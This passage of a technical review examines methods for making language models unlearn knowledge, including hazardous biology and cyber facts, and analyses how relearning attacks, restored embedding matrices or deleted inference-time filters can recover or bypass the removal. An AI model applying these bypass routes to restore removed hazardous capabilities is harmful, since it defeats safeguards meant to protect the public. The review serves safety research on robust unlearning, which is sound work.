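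The experiment with 1,000 facts instead used an additive edit with an AlphaEdit-style constraint, which only penalises overlap with the old outputs. On CounterFact, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of giving the original answer fell from 22.1% to zero, and to 5.1% on paraphrases. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. On a second set of questions, the probability only fell from 33.8% to 25.3%, so most of that knowledge was still available.

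Lin and colleagues also plot the edited layer's outputs before and after the few-example edit. The two sets of outputs separate clearly with ZeroUnlearn and overlap with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The researchers interpret the separation as removal, but adding a large constant vector would separate the two sets just as well.

### Damaging the values that carry a concept

The editing methods above do not identify which values hold the unwanted content. To find such values for the ConceptVectors benchmark, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, converted individual values into rankings of vocabulary tokens and looked for those whose top tokens clearly belonged to one concept, such as Harry Potter. To test each candidate, they added noise to it and confirmed that the model became worse at questions about the concept but still answered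 questions on other subjects well.

Standard unlearning barely changed these values, even where the model had stopped answering. Damaging the values directly removed much of the knowledge and left the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its restrictions. These results support the conclusion from the restoration experiments that fine-tuning mostly suppresses knowledge, and they don't depend on importing activations from another model.

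The benchmark necessarily covers the easy cases, because it includes a concept only if some stored value can be interpreted as representing it, and most values cannot be interpreted. The skills behind hazardous biology may have no such value, or may be spread across many values that also serve other purposes.

PISCES addresses the second difficulty. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) break each value into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts. They remove the features that belong to the target concept and recombine the rest. PISCES edits the MLP's output weights, so it is a value edit in the strict sense. Compared with other methods on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, it improved forgetting only modestly. It made larger gains in sparing related knowledge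 and resisting retraining, where erasing values should help according to the theory.

### When the old answer comes back

Even after a successful edit, a model can return to the old answer when a few words precede the question. Llama 3 8B, edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president, answered Trump but went back to Biden when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They tested three kinds of opening: an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, and a question containing it. With the summaries, the old answer returned in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55% after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. The researchers had filtered the test prompts for cases that showed the effect, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in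 general.

They then looked for the cause inside the model. In the early layers, at the subject's last token, the opening weakened the new answer, but the old answer did not build up and still ranked below the new one. There is therefore little sign that the early layers had kept the original fact. The old answer entered later, through particular attention heads that write to the end of the prompt. Switching off those heads in the ROME-edited model cut the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%.

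Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. As evidence, they split each head's output matrix into its component directions and found that a small share of the directions decoded to the old answer far more often than to the new one. But all of their openings contain the old answer. A head that merely copies a name from earlier in the prompt would produce the same pattern, including the decodable directions, whether or not the weights still linked Biden to the presidency. Openings that mention a third person could separate the two explanations, because a copying head would promote that name too.

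Edits to MLP layers can't reach the copies of some facts that Geva, Bastings and colleagues found in attention heads. A smaller experiment found active heads of the same kind in Llama 3.2 3B models that had undergone unlearning. Removing the top 10% of these heads' relevant directions lowered the probability of the answer the models were meant to forget from 54% to 29%.

Changing output weights doesn't always change stored content. LUNAR, a method by Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), retrains a single down projection so that questions about the material to be forgotten put the model into the internal state it has when it can't answer. Like RMU, it edits values to redirect later computation, and a later test recovered the knowledge.

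### Unlearning in values known to hold the facts

With all of these methods, the editor may have picked the wrong values. Lee and colleagues removed that uncertainty by deciding in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which were the forget set.

They first tested three existing ways of locating knowledge. Each ranked the values by relevance to the forget set, and NPO then trained only the top 10%. Training a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models. That might only mean that the locating methods are poor, so the main experiment assumed a perfect one:

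1. They fine-tuned the model on the retain set alone, which gives a reference model that never saw the forget set.
2. They chose 10% of all values at random and trained the reference model on the forget set while every other weight stayed frozen. Whatever it learned about those authors had to be in the chosen values.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from that point, once by training the chosen values and once by training a different random 10%.

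Extraction strength measures how firmly a model holds an answer, based on how much of the answer's beginning the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer has an extraction strength of 0.8. The table gives the area under the resulting curve of forgetting against retention, and a larger area is better.

| Method | Llama: values with the facts | Llama: other values | OLMo: values with the facts | OLMo: other values |
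|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right values made no detectable difference. All 16 comparisons (four methods, two models and two measures) had p-values of at least 0.31 over five random seeds. A small effect could go undetected with five seeds, but the areas are so close that a large one is unlikely.

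The researchers wondered whether training on the model's answers was too indirect to benefit from knowing where the knowledge was stored, so they trained the MLP outputs in every layer of the Llama model to match those of the reference model. Training the wrong values matched the reference about as well as training the right ones. They concluded that unlearning doesn't depend on one particular set of parameters.

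That conclusion is well supported for changing what a model outputs, but it does not carry over to erasure. When training changed only the other values, the ones that held the facts stayed frozen, so every number that encoded the fictitious authors was unchanged. That model could only have suppressed the facts, yet it scored as well as one whose fact-bearing values had changed. The scores measure how hard it is to elicit an answer by prompting, and they cannot be used to distinguish the two conditions. A held-out relearning attack might have distinguished them, but Lee and colleagues did not run one.

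The setting is also artificial because the models learned fictitious facts through fine-tuning. The researchers say it is unclear whether the result extends to models that learned with all their parameters. In Llama, a tenth of the values is about 46,000 neurons spread across every layer, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether editing the lookup layers in particular helps.

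## Disabling keys through input weights and token embeddings

After a value edit, a layer's keys still respond to the question, which helps an attacker retrain the answer. Disabling the keys should prevent this. Two research groups have each compared editing input weights with editing output weights under the same method, and both had more success with the input weights. However, their comparisons measure only what a model can still do, so they don't show whether the knowledge remains in its weights.

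### Which matrices to train

Sondej and colleagues compared the matrices in three small models (Pythia 14M, SmolLM 135M and Llama 3.2 1B) by training some kinds of matrix and freezing the others. They measured each model's prediction error on the forget set after a fixed amount of relearning, where higher error meant more robust unlearning. To limit damage, they rejected any run in which prediction error on the retain set rose by more than 0.05.

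In the two gated models, training the gate projection worked best. In Pythia, which has no gate, training the first MLP matrix worked best. These matrices have the same role, since each feeds directly into the activation function. The up projection and two of the attention matrices were possible alternatives but helped less consistently. Training the down projection, which holds the values, disrupted retained text so much that the researchers preferred not to train it.

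This ranks the matrices by how far training can raise one error without raising the other. Prediction error has no upper limit, so a model that confidently predicts a wrong word has a higher error than one that rates all words equally likely, regardless of what either model stores. At least one method can also edit output weights without badly damaging the model. RMU, whose published version edits only output weights, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by less than three points when Suslik and colleagues applied it.

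### MUDMAN step by step

The comparison of matrices comes from work on MUDMAN, a method that rehearses the relearning attack while it unlearns. Sondej's team suspects that ordinary unlearning soon makes the parts of a network that hold the knowledge dormant. Backpropagation then can't find them, and unlearning stalls before it has erased them. MUDMAN therefore wakes these parts in a copy of the model, the adversary, and uses the copy to work out what to change in the original:

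1. Every few rounds, it replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. It computes the main model's gradient on a batch from the retain set, adds it to a running average, and uses that average to take a step that preserves the retained text.
3. It trains the adversary on a batch from the forget set, as an attacker would.
4. It computes the unlearning gradient, which shows how to make the adversary worse at that batch, and divides it by its overall length. Without this step, the gradients shrink late in training and unlearning slows down.
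5. It compares the unlearning gradient with the running average, weight by weight, and discards every entry where the two have opposite signs.
6. It applies the remaining entries to the main model.

With g for the unlearning gradient and r for the running average, the change to weight w is proportional to

$$\tilde g_w = \begin{cases} g_w / \lVert g \rVert & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(g_w) = \operatorname{sign}(r_w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

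If raising a weight would help the model forget the biology text but make it worse at other text, MUDMAN leaves that weight alone. About half of the weights pass this test at any time. (Masking selects single weights, whereas the later methods CIR and RepSelect select directions.)

Masking accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, an earlier method that also rehearses the attack. The researchers removed TAR's initial stage, which adds noise to the model's internal vectors, to make the two methods comparable. Normalising the gradient also helped. When Pythia unlearned Python code, its error on the code after relearning was 8.5 with normalisation and 4.8 without.

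Only Llama 3.2 1B was suitable for the hazardous biology test, because the other two models do no better than guessing on WMDP. Llama starts at about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. After the same relearning without any prior unlearning, it scores 43.5%, which is the baseline. The researchers report a 40% improvement over TAR but don't give the accuracies behind it, and they show MUDMAN's accuracy after relearning only as a bar in a chart, without a number. Even perfect unlearning could lower accuracy by only 18.5 points from the baseline, to the 25% expected from guessing.

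The forget set for this test was general text about molecular biology. The researchers allowed the model's MMLU score to fall by at most one point, but they left out the questions on biology and health. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model kept its ordinary knowledge of biology.

The attack was also fairly mild: 240 training passes with plain gradient descent on the same kind of text that the model had unlearned. Plain gradient descent favours a defence that works by shrinking gradients, whereas Adam would not. The researchers also chose MUDMAN's settings by how well they withstood this attack.

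Sondej and colleagues tried relearning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, but dropped it because the results were so erratic. They suspect that some of the added matrices had a lucky starting point. A real attacker could try several starting points and keep the best. They accept that held-out relearning would be needed to determine whether MUDMAN removes a capability or makes it harder to recover.

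### Whether a switched-off neuron stays off

Sondej's team tentatively attributes the gate projection's success to its ability to switch neurons off, since a neuron that is off receives no gradient. This was exactly true in the two-neuron ReLU layer, but the team doesn't report how many neurons were off after unlearning. Llama and SmolLM use SiLU instead of ReLU, so the explanation still needs checking in those models.

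For a gated neuron, let a be the number that the gate weights produce and b the number that the up weights produce. The coefficient is m = SiLU(a) · b, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(a)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$$

The value's gradient is proportional to m. When a is far below zero, SiLU(a) and its slope are both close to zero, so the gate weights, the up weights and the value all receive very little gradient. Setting b to zero also deactivates the neuron, but if the gate is still open, the up weights keep receiving gradient and training can reactivate the neuron. This fits the finding that the gate projection is a better target than the up projection.

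As its input a falls below zero, SiLU drops to a minimum of about −0.28 near a = −1.28, then rises slowly back towards zero. Suppose an edit has pushed a below that point, b is positive, and fitting the attacker's data requires a larger coefficient. The small remaining gradient then moves the gate in the wrong direction for the attacker, pushing a even further down because that brings SiLU(a) closer to zero.

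Changes to the up weights can reactivate the neuron even while its gate is closed. SiLU(a) is slightly negative, so the same training also pushes b down, and once b is negative the product becomes positive. At a = −2, a b of about −4.2 gives the neuron a coefficient of 1. At a = −9, b would have to reach about −900, which is not feasible. How well a closed gate protects the neuron therefore depends on how far a is below zero. Pythia's activation function, GELU, has a similar dip but flattens much faster, and Pythia's neurons have no gate, so there are no separate up weights that could reactivate them this way.

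MUDMAN's design raises another doubt, because its adversary reactivates dormant parts of the network by training on the forget set, as an attacker does. If training couldn't reach switched-off neurons, the adversary couldn't reactivate them either. The researchers' two explanations can both be right only if many neurons are partly off, or off on some inputs and active on others, and an attacker could then reactivate those neurons too.

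Some of the team's failed experiments also suggest that blocked gradients are not the main source of robustness. A key's gradient is a product, so it vanishes if any of its factors does. The researchers tried to shrink the other factors directly, either by suppressing the stream that feeds the keys or by making each neuron's value perpendicular to the gradient arriving at the layer. Both techniques did worse than ordinary unlearning by backpropagation. If blocked gradients were the main source of robustness, they should have worked better. The tests were on Pythia and Python code, mostly of one technique at a time, so they don't refute the explanation.

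### Concepts that return in other neurons

Permanently disabling a neuron gives little protection if other neurons can take over its function. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three older models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

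DistilBERT recovered quickly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.937 to 0.034 and returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The largest share of neurons sensitive to place names was in the last layer before the cut and in a middle layer after retraining. Neurons that picked up the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one that used to react to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later reacted most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo's team warns against drawing a firm link here because the scores varied widely.

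The result for DistilGPT2 is less convincing. Removing the half of its neurons ranked as crucial lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking had apparently selected neurons that contributed less than average to performance, so the model had little to recover.

The study has two limitations as evidence about keys. First, its neuron numbering implies that DistilBERT has 768 neurons per layer, which is the width of the residual stream and a quarter of the width of the MLP layers. The researchers therefore seem to have removed parts of each layer's output rather than the MLP neurons whose keys a key edit would disable. Second, the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model was relearning the task from examples.

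Lo and colleagues thus confirm the result from the two-neuron layer, where neuron 2 began to supply what neuron 1 no longer could. Disabling keys can't stop an attacker who has the removed material from training other neurons on it. But those neurons can learn only what the training data contain or imply, so the experiment provides no evidence that facts missing from the attacker's data would return.

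### Editing both sides of the MLP

The second comparison of keys and values comes from Suslik and colleagues, who edit the weights directly instead of training them. In each layer, they look for small groups of neurons that are active together on text about a concept. For each group they compute two directions in the residual stream: the direction that most activates the group, and the direction in which the group writes. They then reduce both in the neurons concerned:

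$$k_i \leftarrow k_i - \delta_{\text{in}}\,(k_i \cdot f_{\text{in}})\,f_{\text{in}}, \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i - \delta_{\text{out}}\,(v_i \cdot f_{\text{out}})\,f_{\text{out}}$$

f_in and f_out are the two directions, scaled to length 1, and a strength of δ = 1 removes a direction exactly. The edits change fewer than 3% of the neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 2B and fewer than 5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers remark in an appendix that ablating the input weights alone tends to unlearn more than ablating the output weights alone, but they give no figures. Their search for the best settings doesn't provide any either, because every candidate used a strength of at least 1 on each side and so edited both. They also describe the edit for a layer with a single input matrix, whereas the layers in both of their models have two. By the argument about gates, which of the two an editor changes should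 matter.

They still edited both sides because intact values would otherwise remain in the model. This agrees with the theory, in which disabling keys looks effective until something reactivates them. Testing this would require editing each side alone and then retraining on facts that are not in the test. Neither they nor Sondej's team did this.

### Editing what the keys receive

Every key reads from the residual stream, and the stream starts with the token embeddings. EMBER, the main contribution of Suslik's team, edits those embeddings. It changes what the keys receive without changing the keys themselves, and it can run alongside any method that edits MLP layers. To remove Harry Potter, for example, it proceeds as follows:

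1. It collects 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter and 300 from Wikipedia in general, and takes the embeddings of all the tokens that occur in them.
2. It breaks these embeddings down into 100 shared features for Gemma or 200 for Llama. A feature is a direction that a small group of tokens have in common, such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore".
3. It keeps the features that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the Harry Potter sentences as in tokens found only in the general ones. A language model then describes each feature and checks that it really concerns the concept. On average, about two features per concept survive in Gemma and three in Llama.
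4. It subtracts these features from the tokens found only in the Harry Potter sentences.

If Y_{i,t} is the amount of feature z_i in the embedding e_t, the last step is

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where F is the set of features to remove. The edit affects at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama, a tiny part of either vocabulary. After the removal of Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry but asked for more context when the question was who the main character in Harry Potter is.

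The researchers tested 18 concepts, with 50 four-option questions on each. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned the edited model on paragraphs about the concept that contained no direct answers to the test questions. This is close to held-out relearning, but facts about one concept are not fully independent, so the model may have inferred some of the recovered answers from the paragraphs. CRISP, one of the methods they compared, fine-tunes a model to suppress the features that a sparse autoencoder links to the concept. The table shows Llama's accuracy, which was 84% before editing.

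| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| Two-sided MLP edit with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

RMU appeared to work perfectly before the relearning attack, which then restored most of the lost accuracy. EMBER barely changed RMU's score before relearning but lowered it by 23 points afterwards, a difference that would not show up in an ordinary benchmark score. The last row shows the best result, with 35% accuracy after relearning, which is half of RMU's but still above chance.

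A smaller run on five of the concepts, repeated with five random seeds, tested the two parts separately and together. After relearning, Llama scored 54% with the two-sided MLP edit alone, 53% with EMBER alone and 41% with both. RMU and CRISP scored 68% and 74% on the same concepts. Adding EMBER to PISCES, the value edit based on sparse autoencoders, also lowered Llama's accuracy after unlearning, from 52% to 34% on eight concepts.

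Along with this robustness, the two-sided edit and EMBER together lowered Llama's accuracy on neighbouring subjects from 92% to 76% and its MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4%. RMU alone caused slightly smaller drops in both.

Suslik and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that embeddings store part of a concept, and that earlier methods failed because they left that part in place. The edit strengths they used make this less certain. Setting δ = 1 removes the concept's features from the embedding, but they tried values up to 200, and unlearning kept improving until about 50. At δ = 50, the embedding contains 49 times the original component, with its sign reversed. The later layers then receive an input quite unlike anything from training, which may block recognition without erasing anything those layers store.

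The direction of the change matters, since random noise added to the same tokens left Llama at 77% on the concept questions, compared with 46% for EMBER alone. However, this result is equally consistent with a blocked lookup and an erased concept.

An attacker might also bypass the edit without training. Gemma normally uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and for turning the final stream into words, and EMBER changes only the input copy. The researchers acknowledge that someone could copy the intact output matrix over the edited input matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, but its original embeddings are public, so anyone could restore them. A developer who releases only the edited version of a model with separate matrices would avoid this problem.

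Hazardous knowledge may be harder to remove than the concepts in this test. Most were everyday subjects such as golf, baseball, Halloween and Ancient Rome. The closest to hazardous were uranium, heroin, guns and COVID-19, and the questions on them tested general knowledge. These subjects have distinctive words, and EMBER edits only words that appear in text about the concept and not in the general sample. A laboratory procedure may consist almost entirely of words that also appear in texts on harmless biology, which would leave EMBER little to edit. The researchers say that embeddings may not be an effective target for very narrow or rare concepts.

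### Blocking coefficients while the model runs

Some methods act on the coefficients while the model runs and leave all its original weights unchanged. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) proposes two such methods. The paper uses "key" in the model-editing sense, to mean a layer's list of coefficients.

Their method Key Space Detection records these lists while the model works through examples of an unwanted skill, such as school mathematics. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coefficient and draws a box around them:

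$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < m_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

If a later prompt produces a list inside the box, the system stops and replies that the query is not valid. The setting α can be large. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box reaching between 15 and 20 standard deviations each way contained practically all the mathematics prompts and none of the programming ones. Such a wide box can still separate the two skills because a prompt falls outside it if even one of its thousands of coefficients is beyond the limit.

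The second method, Neuron Adjust, changes individual neurons instead of refusing. It looks at the number a that a key feeds into the activation function. If that number is more typical of the unwanted skill than of the skill to keep, the method will often replace it with

$$a' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{a - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

where f marks the statistics for the unwanted skill and r those for the skill to keep. The formula moves the number into the normal range for the retained skill and mirrors it around the mean, as an additional penalty.

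In most tests, Key Space Detection cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and performance on everything else by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less precise. When it removed German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the model also became noticeably worse in at least one other language. The researchers attribute this to Neuron Adjust treating each neuron separately, while Key Space Detection considers all of them together.

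Neither method removes knowledge from the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers could use the box as a filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can delete the check. The tests are also much easier than separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology would be. Mathematics and programming are far apart, and the prompts for each came from a single dataset with its own style, so the box may partly detect the style.

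*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) freezes all the original weights and trains a gate for each selected neuron. The researchers first find parts of the model's answers that trusted documents don't support and where the model's uncertainty is high. They then estimate how much each neuron contributed to those words and select the top 1% in every layer. Each gate is a number γ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts to make the flagged words less likely while keeping other answers the same. Because the method starts from unsupported answers, it suits removing false content better than hazardous facts, which are usually true. The researchers say that removing accurate content requires some other signal of what to remove.

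Although these gates act on coefficients, they have the effect of a value edit:

$$\big((1-\gamma_i)\,m_i\big)\,v_i = m_i\,\big((1-\gamma_i)\,v_i\big)$$

Because γ is the same on every input, these gates are less selective than a key edit. They are also easy to undo while they are separate from the weights, since a model with 7 billion parameters has only about 3,500 to 4,600 of them and deleting them restores the original exactly. A developer could multiply them into the output weights before release, but that would erase a value completely only where γ is 1.

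On Zephyr 7B, the gates lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.4% to 24.8% and on its cyber questions from 45.8% to 24.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training gates on random neurons instead of the selected ones achieved about four fifths of the average drop in WMDP accuracy. Averaged over biology, cyber and chemistry, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.1% with random neurons and to 24.4% with the selected ones.

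In a related test, the team tried to remove knowledge of physics, law and economics, using four-option questions from MMLU. Accuracy dropped to around 15% in each subject. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model can still recognise some of the right answers, though the team presents the result as the strongest forgetting of all the methods compared.

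## Damage to related knowledge and the choice of directions to edit

Most of the edits described so far also removed some harmless knowledge, whichever matrix they changed. A likely reason is that related facts share most of the internal vectors from which training computes its updates. Three recent methods filter out the shared part, and two of them resisted held-out relearning far better than earlier methods did. Unlike the edits in earlier sections, which choose a matrix to change, all three methods choose directions inside a matrix.

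### The two sides of a weight update

A weight matrix W takes in a vector a and puts out z = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. One training step of size η changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where t runs over the tokens of the training text. Each term is an outer product, a grid that holds every entry of g multiplied by every entry of a. On some other input b, the matrix's output then changes by

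$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta \sum_t (a_t \cdot b)\, g_t$$

The dot product a_t · b is the edit's recognition side. It measures how much the new input resembles the training input, and so determines how strongly the edit affects the new input. The gradients g_t are the output side and determine what the edit changes.

Every matrix has both sides. When training changes an MLP layer's input weights, a is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, and g determines which neurons become more or less active. When it changes the output weights, a contains the neurons' coefficients, and g is a direction in the residual stream. A value edit therefore also has a recognition side, because a determines which inputs the edit affects. Changing one neuron's value affects every input that activates the neuron, but a change spread over many values mostly affects inputs whose coefficients are similar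 to a.

The same formula predicts collateral damage. Suppose a small step raises the model's error on one fact, with activation a and gradient g. For a single matrix and token, the error on a second fact, with activation a′ and gradient g′, rises in proportion:

$$\frac{\Delta L'}{\Delta L} \approx \frac{a\cdot a'}{a\cdot a} \times \frac{g\cdot g'}{g\cdot g}$$

The edit damages the second fact only if the two facts overlap on both sides, so removing the overlap on either side can protect it.

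### Why forgetting Paris affects Madrid

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compared the update that would make a small Llama model forget "The capital of France is Paris" with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two updates had a cosine similarity of 84%, so a small first step toward forgetting the Paris fact would affect the Madrid fact 84% as strongly. The activations of the two facts were nearly identical, and the gradients were somewhat less similar. For facts of another kind, such as "Salt contains sodium", the similarity to the Paris update was about 10%.

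A model can make "Paris" less likely in many ways. It can lose the link to France, but also the meaning of "capital" or the habit of giving an answer after "is". *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an earlier progress report by the MUDMAN team, found an overlap of about 75% with "The capital of Italy is Rome" and none with the false statement "The capital of Italy is Paris". The team took this as a sign that the model mostly forgets how to understand "capital" in this context. Such damage could also partly explain why Hong and colleagues saw unrelated answers change along with the targets.

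Making a model forget the concept "capital" suppresses many facts through one change, which is an example of the shared block from the theory of held-out relearning. An attacker who retrains the model on other capitals also restores its knowledge that Paris is a capital. Sondej and Yang therefore attribute both collateral damage and easy recovery to the disruption of shared concepts.

### Projecting out the common directions

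MUDMAN limits damage by masking single weights. Sondej and Yang argue that this is too fine-grained, because an update made of outer products does its damage along whole rows and columns of the matrix. In one test, they used the fact about Rome to predict which parts of the Paris update would harm the fact about Madrid. When they masked single weights, the damage to the Madrid fact was 33% of the useful effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact, compared with 5% when they masked whole rows and columns.

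Rows and columns are still a crude choice, since a single entry of an activation vector usually takes part in representing several things. Their method, CIR, removes directions instead:

1. It runs the model on the forget set and records, for each MLP matrix it trains, the incoming activations and the gradients at the output.
2. It computes the mean of each collection and its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.
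3. On the next pass, it removes the mean and the top 24 components from every activation, and the mean and the top 36 from every gradient.
4. It forms the update from what is left, and recomputes the components after each pass through the forget set.

With μ for the mean scaled to length 1 and p_i for the components, an activation a becomes

$$b = a - (a\cdot\mu)\,\mu, \qquad \tilde a = b - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (b\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

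Removing a shared component from the direction of an edit can protect related knowledge, but it also weakens the edit. Suppose the activation for Paris is (3, 1, 0) and the one for Madrid is (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for "capital". An update to the retrieval keys along the Paris activation affects Madrid 9/10 as much as it affects Paris. Setting the first number to zero changes the update direction to (0, 1, 0), which no longer affects Madrid. The effect on Paris also falls to a tenth of what it was, so the editor needs a step ten times as large to restore it.

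CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang mostly pair it with a loss they call "MLP breaking", which trains the MLP layers until their outputs on hazardous text no longer point in the original direction.

They tested the combination on Llama 3.1 8B, using 112 biology and 165 cyber questions from WMDP. For each question, they generated three short sentences that stated only the fact to be removed, because sentences padded with harmless text caused more damage. They stopped unlearning once the error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Then they retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

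The baselines were gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the residual stream on hazardous text away from its original direction. Neither lowered accuracy by more than one point within the 0.1% limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed them 3%. Even so, CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cyber. The baselines' reductions were close to zero, so these ratios are a poor measure of the size of the effect. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gives the ratios as 30 and 6.

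Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reran CIR with MLP breaking in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and reported plain accuracies. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.0% to 22.1%, and relearning raised it only to 29.7%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy on the cyber questions fell from 57.6% to 20.2%, and relearning raised it to 37.2%, which is 12 points above guessing.

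Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the recovery on cyber comes from questions that a model can guess. The correct answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven questions. CIR also relies on some retain training. Without it, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cyber.

### Whether damage makes unlearning reversible

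Sondej and Yang also claim that the damage done during unlearning predicts how much an attacker can undo. They ran 50 variants of CIR on the cyber questions and noted each model's accuracy when its error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They then continued unlearning and attacked the resulting models. The attacks never raised accuracy above its level at the 0.1% mark, but they could reverse most of the unlearning done after it.

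They suggest this explains the poor results of Deeb and Roger, who allowed a loss of 5% on retained material. But the 0.1% threshold came from trial and error, and was the highest value at which the pattern held in these runs. All 50 runs used one model, one dataset and variants of one method.

Results elsewhere don't support a fixed threshold. When Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with RMU on the years of historical events, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 30.7% and relearning restored it only to 37.4%, even though the error on WikiText rose by 10%, a hundred times the supposed limit of 0.1%. Their cyber model with MLP breaking stayed within that limit but still regained 17 points, about five of which only brought it back to the level of guessing. Neither case is an exact test of the claim, because they measured damage on WikiText and not on the retain set.

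Damage is more plausibly a symptom of editing common directions. Updates along these directions harm other text and are also easy for an attacker to reverse, so damage and reversibility go together when the choice of directions varies between runs. If an editor keeps to rare directions, allowing more damage can make the removal more robust. Results with RepSelect, a later method from the same researchers, show this over a wide range of settings.

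### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, simplify CIR so that it needs only one update and, in its standard form, no retain set:

1. They briefly train a small adapter on the forget set, so that the model readily produces the unwanted material, and leave it active while they compute gradients. They discard it before the final update.
2. They add up the unlearning gradient over the whole forget set without applying it. The result is one matrix G for each MLP matrix.
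3. They split G into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

4. They shrink the 512 strongest pairs and apply the result once.

Each v_i is an input direction, each u_i is an output direction, and σ_i measures the strength of the forget set's overall update along that pair. CIR deletes the top directions, whereas RepSelect divides each by its strength relative to the weakest of the 512, once on the input side and again on the output side. If the strengths were 10, 5 and 1, the first division would make them all 1, and the second would leave 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the pair that was originally strongest would contribute least.

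#### Where the updates go

To explain why this should help, Sondej and colleagues compared the directions that matter for hazardous text (the forget set) with those that matter for ordinary biology (the retain set). In Llama, the top 50 directions of the forget set's activations account for 36.4% of the variance of the retain set's activations. A simulated attacker and the older unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their measured weight change into these 50 directions, while RepSelect put about 6% there. These weight-change percentages count only change within the strongest few hundred directions. A change spread evenly over 400 directions would have 12.5% in the top 50.

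The 36.4% figure appears to come from Llama 3.2 3B. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for most of the detailed results, the top 100 directions account for only 14.4% of the retain set's variance.

That breakdown also conflicts with the paper's description of the weak directions as specific to the forget set. The ten strongest directions account for 19.3% of the variance in hazardous text and 4.5% in ordinary biology, a ratio of 4.3. For the weakest hundred analysed, the ratio is 1.4. The strongest directions are therefore the most typical of hazardous text. They correspond to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", but they don't distinguish one hazardous fact from another. The weak directions respond to particular facts, such as which group built a certain laboratory system. Avoiding the strong directions therefore helps an update target particular facts more than it helps separate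 hazardous from harmless biology.

This also explains why held-out facts resist relearning. An update that can't use directions common to the forget set can't suppress all the facts through one shared change, so an attacker who retrains some of them does little to restore the others. The model may still store the others, each suppressed by its own small change.

#### Results under a fixed budget

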